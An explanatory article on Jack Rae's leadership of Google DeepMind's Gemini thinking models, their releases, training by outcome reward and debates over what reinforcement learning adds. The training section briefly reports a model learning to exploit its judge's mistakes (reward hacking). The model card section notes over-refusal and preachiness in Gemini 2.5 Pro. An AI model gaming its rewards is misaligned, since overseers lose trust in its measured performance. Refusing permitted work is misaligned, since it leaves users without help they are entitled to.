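# Jack Rae and the Gemini thinking models at Google DeepMind

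## Jack Rae's role and the releases from December 2024 to June 2025

A thinking model is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it gives its final answer. "Thinking model" is Google's term; other companies mostly say "reasoning model". The intermediate text is called thoughts, or chain of thought. Google released its first thinking model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, in December 2024, and a much more capable one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in March 2025. Jack Rae, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was the technical lead for this work. He left for Meta in June 2025.

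Language models read and write text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. They are first pretrained, which means they learn to predict the next token in a very large body of data. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the behaviour that earned reward.

An ordinary model begins its answer with the first token it writes. Doshi (2025), a product director for Gemini, explained in *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Flash* that a Gemini 2.5 model can first work out what the prompt is asking, break the task into parts and plan a response. How much of this it does depends on the question. Doshi's examples were the number of provinces in Canada, which needs little thinking, and the maximum bending stress in a loaded steel beam, which needs a lot. Every token of thought takes time and computing power. Researchers call this computing power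 test-time compute, because the model uses it when someone runs it rather than during training.

### From pretraining to thinking

Most of what outsiders know about Rae's role comes from Rae himself, especially from *Scaling "Thinking"*, a long interview with Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The podcast published the interview on 5 April 2025, eleven days after Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

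Rae joined DeepMind in 2014 and first worked on episodic memory, which for a neural network means storing particular experiences and recalling them later. Rae's doctorate at University College London was on the same problem. Rae's later, better-known work was about scale. According to AI Engineer's *Jack Rae*, a conference speaker's profile, Rae led the research on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and co-authored the paper on Chinchilla, which had 70 billion. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with roughly the same amount of training computation, which showed that developers had been making models too big and training them on too little data.

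Rae announced a move to OpenAI in July 2022, according to the entry *Jack Rae* in the online encyclopedia IQ.wiki, which is not a strong source. AI Engineer's profile also credits him with contributing to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report.

The date of Rae's return to Google is less certain. Rae told Labenz about working "last year" with Google's researchers on long context (context is the material a model can take in at once), in the run-up to their original breakthrough. Google made Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that came out of that work, available on its developer interface in April 2024. So Rae was back by the first months of 2024 at the latest, and possibly much earlier. At Google, Rae co-led pretraining for Gemini and then took on the work on thinking. Rae told Labenz that pretraining had taken up most of Rae's career.

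### The reasoning groups

Rae told The Cognitive Revolution that Google assembled its groups for thinking and test-time compute in "September, October time" of 2024. Within a month or so they had what they regarded as modelling breakthroughs, and in December they shipped an experimental model. The groups had earlier work to build on. Rae said that for at least a year Google had been relying more and more on reinforcement learning to improve Gemini's reasoning, and had already released models trained that way.

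OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Labenz asked why so many laboratories had arrived at nearly the same design at nearly the same time. Rae answered that the field now has so many able people and so much computing power that even small hints of where a model is improving lead everyone to work in the same area. He did not say that o1 had prompted Google's work, and he declined to speak for other companies. The dates are consistent with o1 having prompted it, however, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.0 "Flash Thinking" is Google's answer to OpenAI's o1* makes the connection in its title.

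Sources differ somewhat on who led the work. The Decoder's article describes Flash Thinking as apparently the first result of the work of Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Shazeer had left Google to found Character.AI and returned through a deal worth up to $2.5 billion. heise's *Google makes "reasoning model" based on Gemini available* also describes Shazeer as "apparently" having a major role, and mentions several of his posts on X. Neither article mentions Rae. Summify's *Jack Ray*, a machine-made summary of a video that misspells both men's names, describes Rae and Shazeer as leading the reasoning effort together. The summary is poor evidence, but shared leadership is the reading that fits all the other sources. Google's *Hear more about AI “thinking models” in our latest podcast* describes Rae only as a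 "Principal Scientist" who has come to talk about the models.

People senior to Rae announced the models publicly. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, introduced Flash Thinking on X, as Maginative reported, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, introduced 2.5 Pro.

Rae was careful about the limits of the role, telling Labenz that 2.5 Pro had been "a true Gemini team effort" and crediting the pretraining and post-training teams alongside the thinking team. Pretraining produces the base model, and post-training is everything developers do to it afterward, including reinforcement learning. The announcement supports Rae's account. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) attributed the new level of performance to "a significantly enhanced base model with improved post-training". Part of the improvement from Flash Thinking to 2.5 Pro therefore did not come from thinking,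 and Google has not said how large that part was.

A separate group handled agents, which are models that take actions as well as answer, and Rae said that work was outside "my area of expertise". Rae said the decision on whether to show users the model's thoughts drew on the safety team, researchers and leaders such as Kavukcuoglu and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and added, "this isn't something I weigh in on".

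### The releases

Google released thinking models in quick succession, and several of the entries below are new versions of a model already out. The dates come from Google's changelog for its developer interface, except the last, which comes from *Gemini 2.5* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025).

| Date | Model | Status | Main specifications or changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 December 2024 | 2.0 Flash Thinking | Experimental | 32,000 tokens in, 8,000 out |
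| 21 January 2025 | 2.0 Flash Thinking | Experimental | 1 million tokens in, longer output, can run code |
| 25 March 2025 | 2.5 Pro | Experimental | 1 million tokens in, 64,000 out, thinking always on |
| 4 April 2025 | 2.5 Pro | Preview | Paid use begins |
| 17 April 2025 | 2.5 Flash | Preview | 1 million tokens in, 64,000 out, thinking optional |
| 6 May 2025 | 2.5 Pro | Preview | Better at code and at calling outside functions |
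| 5 June 2025 | 2.5 Pro | Preview | Adaptive thinking |
| 17 June 2025 | 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash | Generally available | No change from the latest previews |

Flash Thinking was a variant of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model that Google had released eight days before. It was visibly an experiment, which took in text and images but wrote only text, and could not use search or run code. Google's *Thinking Mode*, the original documentation, explains that developers received each reply in two parts, thoughts and answer, with the thoughts marked so that a program could separate them. In longer conversations, the model by default received its answer from the previous turn but not its earlier thoughts.

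The January update raised the input limit about thirtyfold. Li (2025) listed a "reduced likelihood of thought-answer contradictions" among the improvements in *Updated Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental model now available*. This means the December model had sometimes reasoned to one conclusion and then answered with another.

With 2.5 Pro, thinking was no longer limited to a separate variant, and Kavukcuoglu wrote that Google would build it into all its models from then on. The combination of thinking and a long context mattered to early users. Labenz pasted in a research codebase of 400,000 tokens, too big for any rival model Labenz could have used, and asked for an extension that would change the existing code as little as possible. Labenz had used earlier Gemini models that accepted that much text, but had never been sure they fully understood it. This is one enthusiastic user's impression,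 as Labenz acknowledged, mentioning the lack of strong benchmarks. Rae agreed that the two abilities had turned out to "stack", and that some problems needed both.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was cheaper than 2.5 Pro, let developers turn thinking off or limit it. 9to5Google reported that Flash had a context window of 1 million tokens, the same as 2.5 Pro's.

### The missing model card

A model card, or system card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its evaluations, limits and safety tests. Google released 2.5 Pro without one. *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (TechCrunch, 2025) noted that Google was among the first to propose the practice, in 2019.

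Labenz raised this near the end of the interview, saying listeners would be upset if he didn't. Rae answered that Google releases experimental models to get feedback from consumers and developers and to learn the models' limitations. He said the experimental label meant that Google did not do "the full provisioning", and that system cards would come "when the model is made generally available". TechCrunch had reported much the same explanation from Google two days earlier.

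Labenz then asked whether the safety testing was finished. Rae said that Google's testing before release was extensive, probably unprecedented in the industry, and included red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. But Rae added that experimental models might get a different "tier" of testing, and that user feedback was partly a form of testing. Outside red teamers took part, though Rae would not say who they were.

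The critics were worried about the second half of that answer. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, published within days of the launch, had called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. It cited Google's July 2023 commitment at the White House to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The scope included models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and Google was advertising 2.5 Pro as one. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, added two later pledges. One was a code of conduct that the G7 countries had drawn up in October 2023. The other came from the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where Google also agreed to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models. Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American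 government institutes had tested 2.5 Pro, but its spokesperson said that the company had run its own evaluations before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

The White House wording covers public releases, and the passages that the critics quoted make no exception for experimental ones. They also set no deadline, so a late report could still comply. But Google had not been following the rule Rae described. It had made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available on 5 February 2025, and TechCrunch found on 3 April that this model had no card either. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's cards, dates the one for 2.0 Flash to 15 April. The "experimental" label was also becoming harder to justify, because by the time the interview came out, Google had been charging for a preview version of 2.5 Pro for a day.

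Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, three weeks after the launch and two months before general availability, which was sooner than Rae had led Labenz to expect. The card is short, with a page of benchmark scores and five automated comparisons with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, including a 3.6% fall in violations of text safety policies. Google named over-refusal and a sometimes "preachy" tone as the main safety limitations. It listed evaluations under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, among the kinds of testing it does, but the card includes no results from them. Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, and a full technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available.

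Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this "meager documentation" and evidence of "a race to the bottom". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Bankston saw two possible explanations: Google had not finished testing its most powerful model before releasing it, or it had finished and now had a policy of withholding results until every user had access. Rae's remarks give some support to both, since Rae described a lower tier of provisioning and a rule that ties the card to general availability. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

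General availability came on 17 June and the longer report in late June; Google DeepMind's list dates the latest version of the 2.5 Pro card to 27 June. Google was more or less on time counting from general availability, as Rae did, but it took three months counting from the day the public could first use the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that counted from first public access and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they asked Google, among other things, to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, which would rule out the answer Rae had given. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments and said that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, which it had declined to tell Nolan and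 Kahn in April.

### The move to Meta

Rae had left by then, and on 11 June 2025 Bloomberg reported that he was joining a new "superintelligence" team at Meta (the story is also in The Star as *Meta taps top researchers from Google, Sesame for new AI lab*). Rae confirmed the move but declined to say more. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was recruiting about 50 people, many of them in person, after the company's Llama 4 model was poorly received. Meta was offering packages worth tens of millions of dollars over several years, though nobody has reported Rae's. In the April interview, Labenz had said that Meta was perhaps the only leading developer that had not yet seriously adopted reasoning models.

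The news broke six days before 2.5 Pro became generally available. Rae is now a Distinguished Scientist in Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to IQ.wiki. AI Engineer describes the work there as frontier-model training and reasoning, which is close to what Rae did at Google.

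## How the Gemini models were trained to think

### The bottleneck

In June 2025, shortly before the news of Rae's move to Meta, *Thinking Deeper in Gemini* (Rae, 2025) described the history of language models as a series of bottlenecks. In 1948 Claude Shannon built a model that predicted each word from the one before it, using word counts worked out by hand. Shannon lacked data and computers. In the 2000s Google had both and trained similar models on trillions of tokens, but these models could look back only a few words because the storage needed grew exponentially with context length. Recurrent neural networks got around this by compressing all the earlier text into a fixed-size state, which lost detail. Attention, the mechanism behind the transformer, keeps a representation of every earlier token and draws on these as needed.

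Rae argued that by 2024 the bottleneck was computation. Developers still trained their models to answer immediately. A language model runs the text through all its layers once for each token it produces, so it makes only one pass between the end of the question and the first token of the answer, however hard the question is. A larger model does more computation per pass, but Rae wanted users to be able to use a thousand or a million times as much computation on a hard problem and very little on an easy one.

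The limit applies only to what happens before the answer starts. An ordinary model can reason in the answer itself, and users had found that telling it to think step by step often made it do so. Google added a separate stage for reasoning and trained the model to use it well.

In the thinking stage, the model writes a token, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the layers again to get the next token. Every later pass can use anything the model has already written, such as an intermediate sum. The loop ends when the model produces a marker that closes the thoughts and begins the answer, so the model can learn how long to continue thinking.

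Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of thoughts and then a 200-token answer. It has generated 10,200 tokens instead of 200, or 51 times as many. The computation grows by roughly the same factor, leaving aside the work of reading the prompt and the fact that each new token takes somewhat more computation as the text gets longer.

The price could rise faster than the number of tokens. When Google released its preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash in April 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that output cost about six times as much with thinking on. That was the price per token, so the extra tokens raised the total further. If thoughts cost the same per token as the rest of the output, the long reply in the example would have cost about 300 times as much as the short one. Google later removed the difference, and Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* lists a single output price for 2.5 Flash,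 $2.50 per million tokens. At that price, the long reply costs about 2.6 cents and the short one 0.05 cents.

Many requests need far less thinking than this. The software developer Simon Willison asked the April preview to draw a pelican riding a bicycle and left the amount of thinking up to the model. It used 2,702 thinking tokens, and Willison's log lists 4,266 output tokens.

### Rewarding the answer

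Extra tokens help only if the model uses them well. Rae explained that Google trained it to do so by giving it a positive reward when it solved a task and a negative one when it didn't. This outcome reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on the steps that led to it. Through training, the model becomes more likely to produce the kind of thoughts that came before correct answers. Rae found it "kind of remarkable" that such a vague signal works, and said the team hadn't known how much structure a reasoning stage would need.

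According to Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models (2025), Google used more computing power for reinforcement learning than it had for Gemini 1.5, changed the algorithm to keep long training runs stable, and included tasks that require several actions or the use of tools. Some rewards were verifiable, meaning a program could check the result, and others came from a model that evaluated the responses. The report doesn't give formulas for any of these methods.

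For a formula one has to look elsewhere. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and what follows is a public analogue, since nothing shows that Google used the same calculation. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero in this way:

1. The model writes several complete attempts at the same question, each with thoughts and an answer. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek added a small formatting requirement, that the thoughts appear between the proper markers.
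3. Each attempt gets a score relative to the others, called its advantage: its own reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The formula limits how much a single update can count, and penalizes the model for drifting far from a recent copy of itself.

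If 3 of 8 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each correct attempt scores about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. If only 1 of the 8 is correct, it scores about +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the useful problems are those it solves only some of the time.

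The score covers the whole attempt. In the example, a mistake in the thoughts gets the same +1.29 as the later step that corrected it, as long as the answer was right. Training therefore favors good habits only on average, over many attempts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 attempts per step for 10,400 steps. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its thoughts grew longer, although nobody had instructed it to think for longer. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its thoughts, often where the model was rechecking its work.

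The analogy with Gemini is weakest on the use of models as judges. DeepSeek did not use model judges for its reasoning tasks because it had found that, in large-scale training, the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Google used model judges but has not said for which tasks.

Google's researchers saw self-correction too. Rae showed the audience an early trace in which the model had to predict an integer. In its thoughts, it proposed a hypothesis, tested it, wrote that the formula did not hold, and tried a different approach. Rae had told The Cognitive Revolution that the team had hoped this behaviour would emerge from reinforcement learning but "didn't really know if it was possible" until it appeared in their own experiments. This single trace, picked for a talk, shows that the behaviour occurred, but not how often it did or how much it improved the answers.

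### Human data and the simplest recipe

It is harder to tell how much of this behaviour emerged by itself in the models Google released. Rae told The Cognitive Revolution that the team would use whatever recipe gave the best final model, though Rae prefers the simplest one that works, with as few assumptions as possible about how a model ought to reason. The team explored human data, synthetic data from other models, and behaviour that arose from reinforcement learning alone, then kept the mixture that did best. Rae wouldn't say what the mixture was, so some of the self-correction in the released models could have come from examples.

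Labenz had often asked experts to record their reasoning as they worked, because even a few such examples made a fine-tuned model much better at a narrow task, but he had found it very hard to get people to do it. Rae agreed that this was hard, because so much of people's thinking never takes the form of words that they struggle to transcribe it faithfully. He had found it hard to get much value from reasoning that people wrote down on instruction.

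In Rae's view, a pretrained model has already seen many examples of reasoning, because people writing essays and online discussions often explain, unprompted, how they will tackle a problem or why they hold a view. Rae thought this was partly why models learn to think so readily. He also saw value in records of how people carry out open-ended tasks, including their calculations and actions.

DeepSeek's experience fits this fairly well. R1-Zero learned to solve hard problems with no human examples of reasoning, but its thoughts were difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek first trained the released model, R1, on thousands of examples written in a more conversational style, mainly to make its thoughts readable.

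Gemini's thoughts were usually in English, even when the question wasn't, and in the original Flash Thinking they tended to follow a template. Rae wanted to get rid of the template, partly because a model that breaks down every problem the same way may be wasting some of its thinking.

### Did progress only look sudden?

Labenz asked why such a simple method had started working everywhere at once. Rae replied that it had been working for a while, as in Google's earlier reinforcement learning on Gemini, and that internal measurements had shown "almost like scarily predictable improvement". Rae compared this to Moore's law, the long, steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Nobody could predict which change to the recipe would help, but the changes added up to a trend. The public saw only separate releases, and took notice when one crossed a threshold of usefulness.

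The table gives a partial check, using Google's published scores on AIME 2025 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The scores come from the technical report, except those in the row with thinking off, which come from Google DeepMind.

| Model | Thinking | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | None | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | 17.5% | 58.1% |
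| Gemini 2.0 Flash | None | 29.7% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 61.6% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 72.0% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 88.0% | 86.4% |

The Flash models are the fairest sequence for judging the pace of improvement, because they are successive versions of the same product. Over three releases, their scores on the science questions rose by 15.2 points and then 17.6, a fairly steady rise. Their mathematics scores rose by 15.0 points and then 42.3. The further rise to 2.5 Pro isn't evidence about pace, since Google made 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro generally available on the same day.

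Most of 2.5 Flash's improvement over 2.0 Flash in mathematics remains when thinking is off. In that mode it scored 31.9 points higher than 2.0 Flash, and turning thinking on added another 10.4. Training the model to think may account for more than a quarter of the total gain, because the same training shaped the model in both modes, and with thinking off it can still work through a problem in its answer. The base model had also changed, and the published scores don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

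The table also omits Flash Thinking. According to 9to5Google, the January 2025 version scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, between 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash. It scored 73.3% on AIME 2024, a different exam. *Gemini Thinks Faster*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 35.5% for the "previous version". If that means December's thinking model, accuracy doubled in a month, but the figure may be for the ordinary 2.0 Flash. Hassabis called the January result "super fast progress".

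Rae was talking about internal measurements, which Google hasn't published, but other developers have described theirs. *DeepSeek-R1* shows thinking time climbing steadily through training, but both accuracy and the length of attempts jump at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), about the first model from the laboratory Rae joined, reports "smooth, predictable gains" as reinforcement learning continued, including on tasks the model had not seen in training.

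So Rae's claim seems right when a fixed recipe gets more and more training, and less right when the recipe changes. His own description of the work also suggests this: he told Labenz that when five things are broken, a researcher can fix one and see no improvement, and that it takes several rounds of this before "the whole thing starts to shine".

All these scores are now out of date. Even in mid-2025, the top AIME scores were close to the maximum. The technical report lists 92.7% for OpenAI's o4-mini, ahead of 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI, a research group that rates models on a combined index of many benchmarks, ranked January's Flash Thinking 4th of 89 models at its release and now ranks it 152nd of 248. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard expert questions, Flash Thinking scored 7% and 2.5 Pro scored 21.6%. The best score Epoch AI lists is 55%.

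### Overthinking

An outcome reward does not favor brevity, so a model can learn to keep thinking long after it has enough to answer. Rae acknowledged in the June talk that Gemini models sometimes overthought, and called this an area of active research. He had told MIT Technology Review in April that it was hard to define which tasks are suited to thinking.

Google DeepMind compared the same models with thinking off and on. Thinking raised 2.5 Flash's score from 34.1% to 54.3% on a test of finding and using details scattered through texts of up to 128,000 tokens, which is good support for Rae's view that thinking and long context "stack". On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, its single-attempt score fell from 50.0% to 48.9% with thinking on, and the smaller 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 31.6% to 27.6%.

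Google introduced a thinking budget, which lets developers limit the number of tokens a model uses for thoughts. Rae presented it as a finer control over the tradeoff between quality and cost than developers had before, when they could only choose a larger or smaller model.

The budget also let Google test the effect of thinking more cleanly. For the technical report, Google varied only the budget, and accuracy on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and a coding benchmark rose with it. Rae's talk included a chart of successive Gemini releases in which scores in mathematics, code and science rose with test-time compute, plotted on a logarithmic scale, but those releases differed in much besides compute, according to the conference's written version of the talk. The budget experiment is therefore much better evidence that the extra thinking itself helps, at least on problems of this kind.

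Google kept working on efficiency, and in May 2025 it announced an updated 2.5 Flash that used 20–30% fewer tokens, according to Slashdot's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Models Gain "Deep Think" Reasoning*. Google has since given up the fine control that Rae described. Developers choose among a few thinking levels for Gemini 3 and later models, according to Google Cloud's documentation, and Android Authority (2026) reported in May that users of the Gemini app were getting a choice between "standard" and "extended". This is arguably closer to Rae's other wish, that thinking should "just work" without much tuning.

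A budget cuts thoughts short in a model that has already learned to write long ones. For Muse Spark, released in April 2026, Meta instead discouraged long thoughts during training by rewarding correct answers and subtracting a penalty for thinking time. Meta hasn't published the size of the penalty. If it were, for example, 0.01 points per 1,000 tokens, a correct answer worth 1 point would earn 0.90 after 10,000 tokens of thought and 0.98 after 2,000. Among correct attempts, the shorter ones would then have the higher advantage.

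On AIME and some other tests, Meta found that the model at first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then led it to solve problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls "thought compression". After that, its solutions grew longer again and its scores rose further. Rae had named efficient thinking as a goal before leaving Google, and he now works at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, which built Muse Spark. But Meta's post does not mention him, and no source credits him with the penalty.

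### Deep Think

A longer chain of thought takes more time to generate, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Deep Think, an experimental mode of 2.5 Pro that Google gave to trusted testers in June 2025, has the model follow several lines of thought in parallel. According to the technical report, it produces multiple hypotheses and critiques them before settling on an answer. Rae said that the parallel chains can draw on one another, and that Google intended the mode for problems hard enough that a user would submit a question and come back later.

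Rae's example was an algebra problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write full proofs. The model started a proof by contradiction, tried one approach using Rolle's theorem and another using Newton's inequalities, and combined them into a correct proof. Rae showed this as an animation and admitted that there wasn't much to learn from it. Google has not explained how the chains exchange their results.

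Rae said that in January 2025 the best available model had made almost no progress on this olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro now placed at about the 50th percentile of the human participants, and Deep Think at about the 65th, which means it did better than roughly 65% of the contestants, who are strong young mathematicians. Rae didn't say who graded the proofs or how much more computation Deep Think had used to gain the extra 15 percentile points.

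Parallel thinking also shortens the wait for an answer, because several chains can run at once. Meta gives this as its reason for Muse Spark's Contemplating mode, in which several agents reason side by side. Meta compares the mode directly to Deep Think and reports that it scores 58% on Humanity's Last Exam. Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and its researcher Yi Tay discusses that work in Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore* (2026).

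## What reinforcement learning adds to pretraining, and Rae's route to AGI

Rae had worked on pretraining for most of his career, but he did not think it would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The argument he gave The Cognitive Revolution in April 2025 runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that predicts the next token better can also compress text better.
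2. The best possible compressor of text would have the best model of the process that generates the text.
3. Even that model would not necessarily follow instructions, or do things that nobody has done before.
4. AGI therefore needs more than pretraining. Reinforcement learning has to teach the model new skills, because reshaping what it learned by imitating people would not take it past them.

### Prediction and compression

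Rae had held the first half of this view for years. In February 2023, while at OpenAI, he gave a talk called "Compression for AGI" at a Stanford seminar. According to the abstract, included in Fu's (2023) announcement, *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, the idea comes from a hypothesis more than 70 years old that models learn more general capabilities from their data when they compress it better.

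The link works because a compressor can use short codes for tokens that a model predicts are likely and long codes for unlikely ones. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that a token to which the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, and that the length of the compressed text is the sum of these bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/4 takes two. Anyone with a copy of the same model can reverse the process and recover the text exactly.

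Suppose a weather log contains only the words "rain" and "sun", and each entry has a 75% chance of being "rain", whatever came before. A model that gives each word 50% needs 1,000 bits to encode 1,000 entries. A model that gives "rain" 75% uses 0.415 bits for each "rain" and 2 bits for each "sun", or about 811 bits in total on average. An overconfident model that gives "rain" 90% uses fewer bits for each "rain" but 3.3 for each "sun", and averages about 944 in total. Any model whose probabilities differ from the true ones needs more bits on average than the 75% model.

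That minimum is the entropy of the log, the part that nobody can predict. Rae called the equivalent for text the "noise floor". Pretraining pushes a model towards it by minimizing the average code length. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes current training as having a maximum-compression objective.

Claude Shannon worked out the connection between prediction and code length in the 1940s. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff extended it to data from an unknown source. His ideal predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts from the weighted mixture. No real computer can run it, but it formalizes the idea that finding a short description of data means finding the pattern behind it.

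Rae said this was the one place where he had strong theoretical conviction. But the theory is about ideal compressors, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) points out that the known results do not yet give guarantees for actual large language models. The weather example also shows that a model can win by "modelling the process" while knowing nothing about clouds. Rae's view depends on text being so varied that a model can't predict it well without learning a great deal about the world. The evidence for this is empirical. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that language models' benchmark scores rise almost in a straight line as their compression improves.

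A perfect predictor of text would reproduce bad reasoning as well as good, because people write both. According to Rae, reinforcement learning makes the model drop most of the behaviours it learned from text and concentrate on a few useful ones. If training goes well, the model also learns "to compose maybe some more primitive skills" into larger ones. Labenz asked whether models learn anything fundamentally new during reinforcement learning, and Rae answered, "My sense is they have to."

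This argument starts from what AGI would require. Someone could accept all of it and still doubt that language models will reach AGI, so the claim that they will needs separate evidence.

### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

That same month, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) published evidence in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't add reasoning ability. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The score on one attempt shows how reliable a model is, while the score on 256 attempts shows roughly how many problems it can solve at all. A model that has gained new abilities should improve on both.

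In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems with an outcome reward. They kept 821 similar problems for testing.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
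| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model about four times as likely to solve a training problem on the first try, but slightly reduced the number it could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and in coding and visual problems. Given enough attempts, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a batch of about 50 coding problems, though, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

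With so many attempts, a model could get some of these answers by luck, since every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems, and in five of the six clear cases they found at least one valid solution. Luck is also unlikely to explain the coding results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

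The training method gives a reason to expect this result. A model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, so reinforcement learning can directly reward only what the model already sometimes gets right.

But the experiment was small, with about 1,000 attempts per step and some 460,000 in all. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a much larger model, used more than 5 million. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether more training would change it. Google hasn't released the base models behind Gemini, so outsiders can't repeat the test on them.

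Some later studies did train for longer. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reported that prolonged training let a model solve some problems that the base model had failed even with extensive sampling. But *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reported that short training mainly taught models to format their answers properly, and that sustained training added a modest gain in reasoning. Given up to 64 attempts at each of 29 school mathematics problems that one small model had got right only after training, the base model solved them all.

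Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) give much better evidence for Rae's side in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They invented a small formal language in which rules replace strings of letters with single letters, and pretrained a model only on single applications of the rules. They then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right final letter. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed, so the model needed shortcuts. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", a model can learn to turn "bae" straight into "a".

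At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The shortcuts became more common only from about training step 5,000 and overtook single-rule steps at about training step 12,500, so a short experiment would not have shown them. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty, with 40 circuits each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts, while the original rarely solved any in 1,024. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly used a shortcut that it had never needed in training.

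These procedures are new, although the tasks were artificial and a length limit made them difficult. The model already had all the rules it needed and learned a shorter way to use them. Even this depended on pretraining, since the shortcuts never reliably appeared when the pretraining data contained fewer long chains of reductions.

In other experiments, models often failed to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had become good at two separate mathematical skills through reinforcement learning usually failed on problems that needed both. Qu (2026) offers an explanation in *Primitives and Paths*. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, rotating the digits and adding three to the first one. The models did each operation almost perfectly, but they never solved a test problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning then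 did not help two of the models, but it raised the third's single-attempt success rate to 47.6%.

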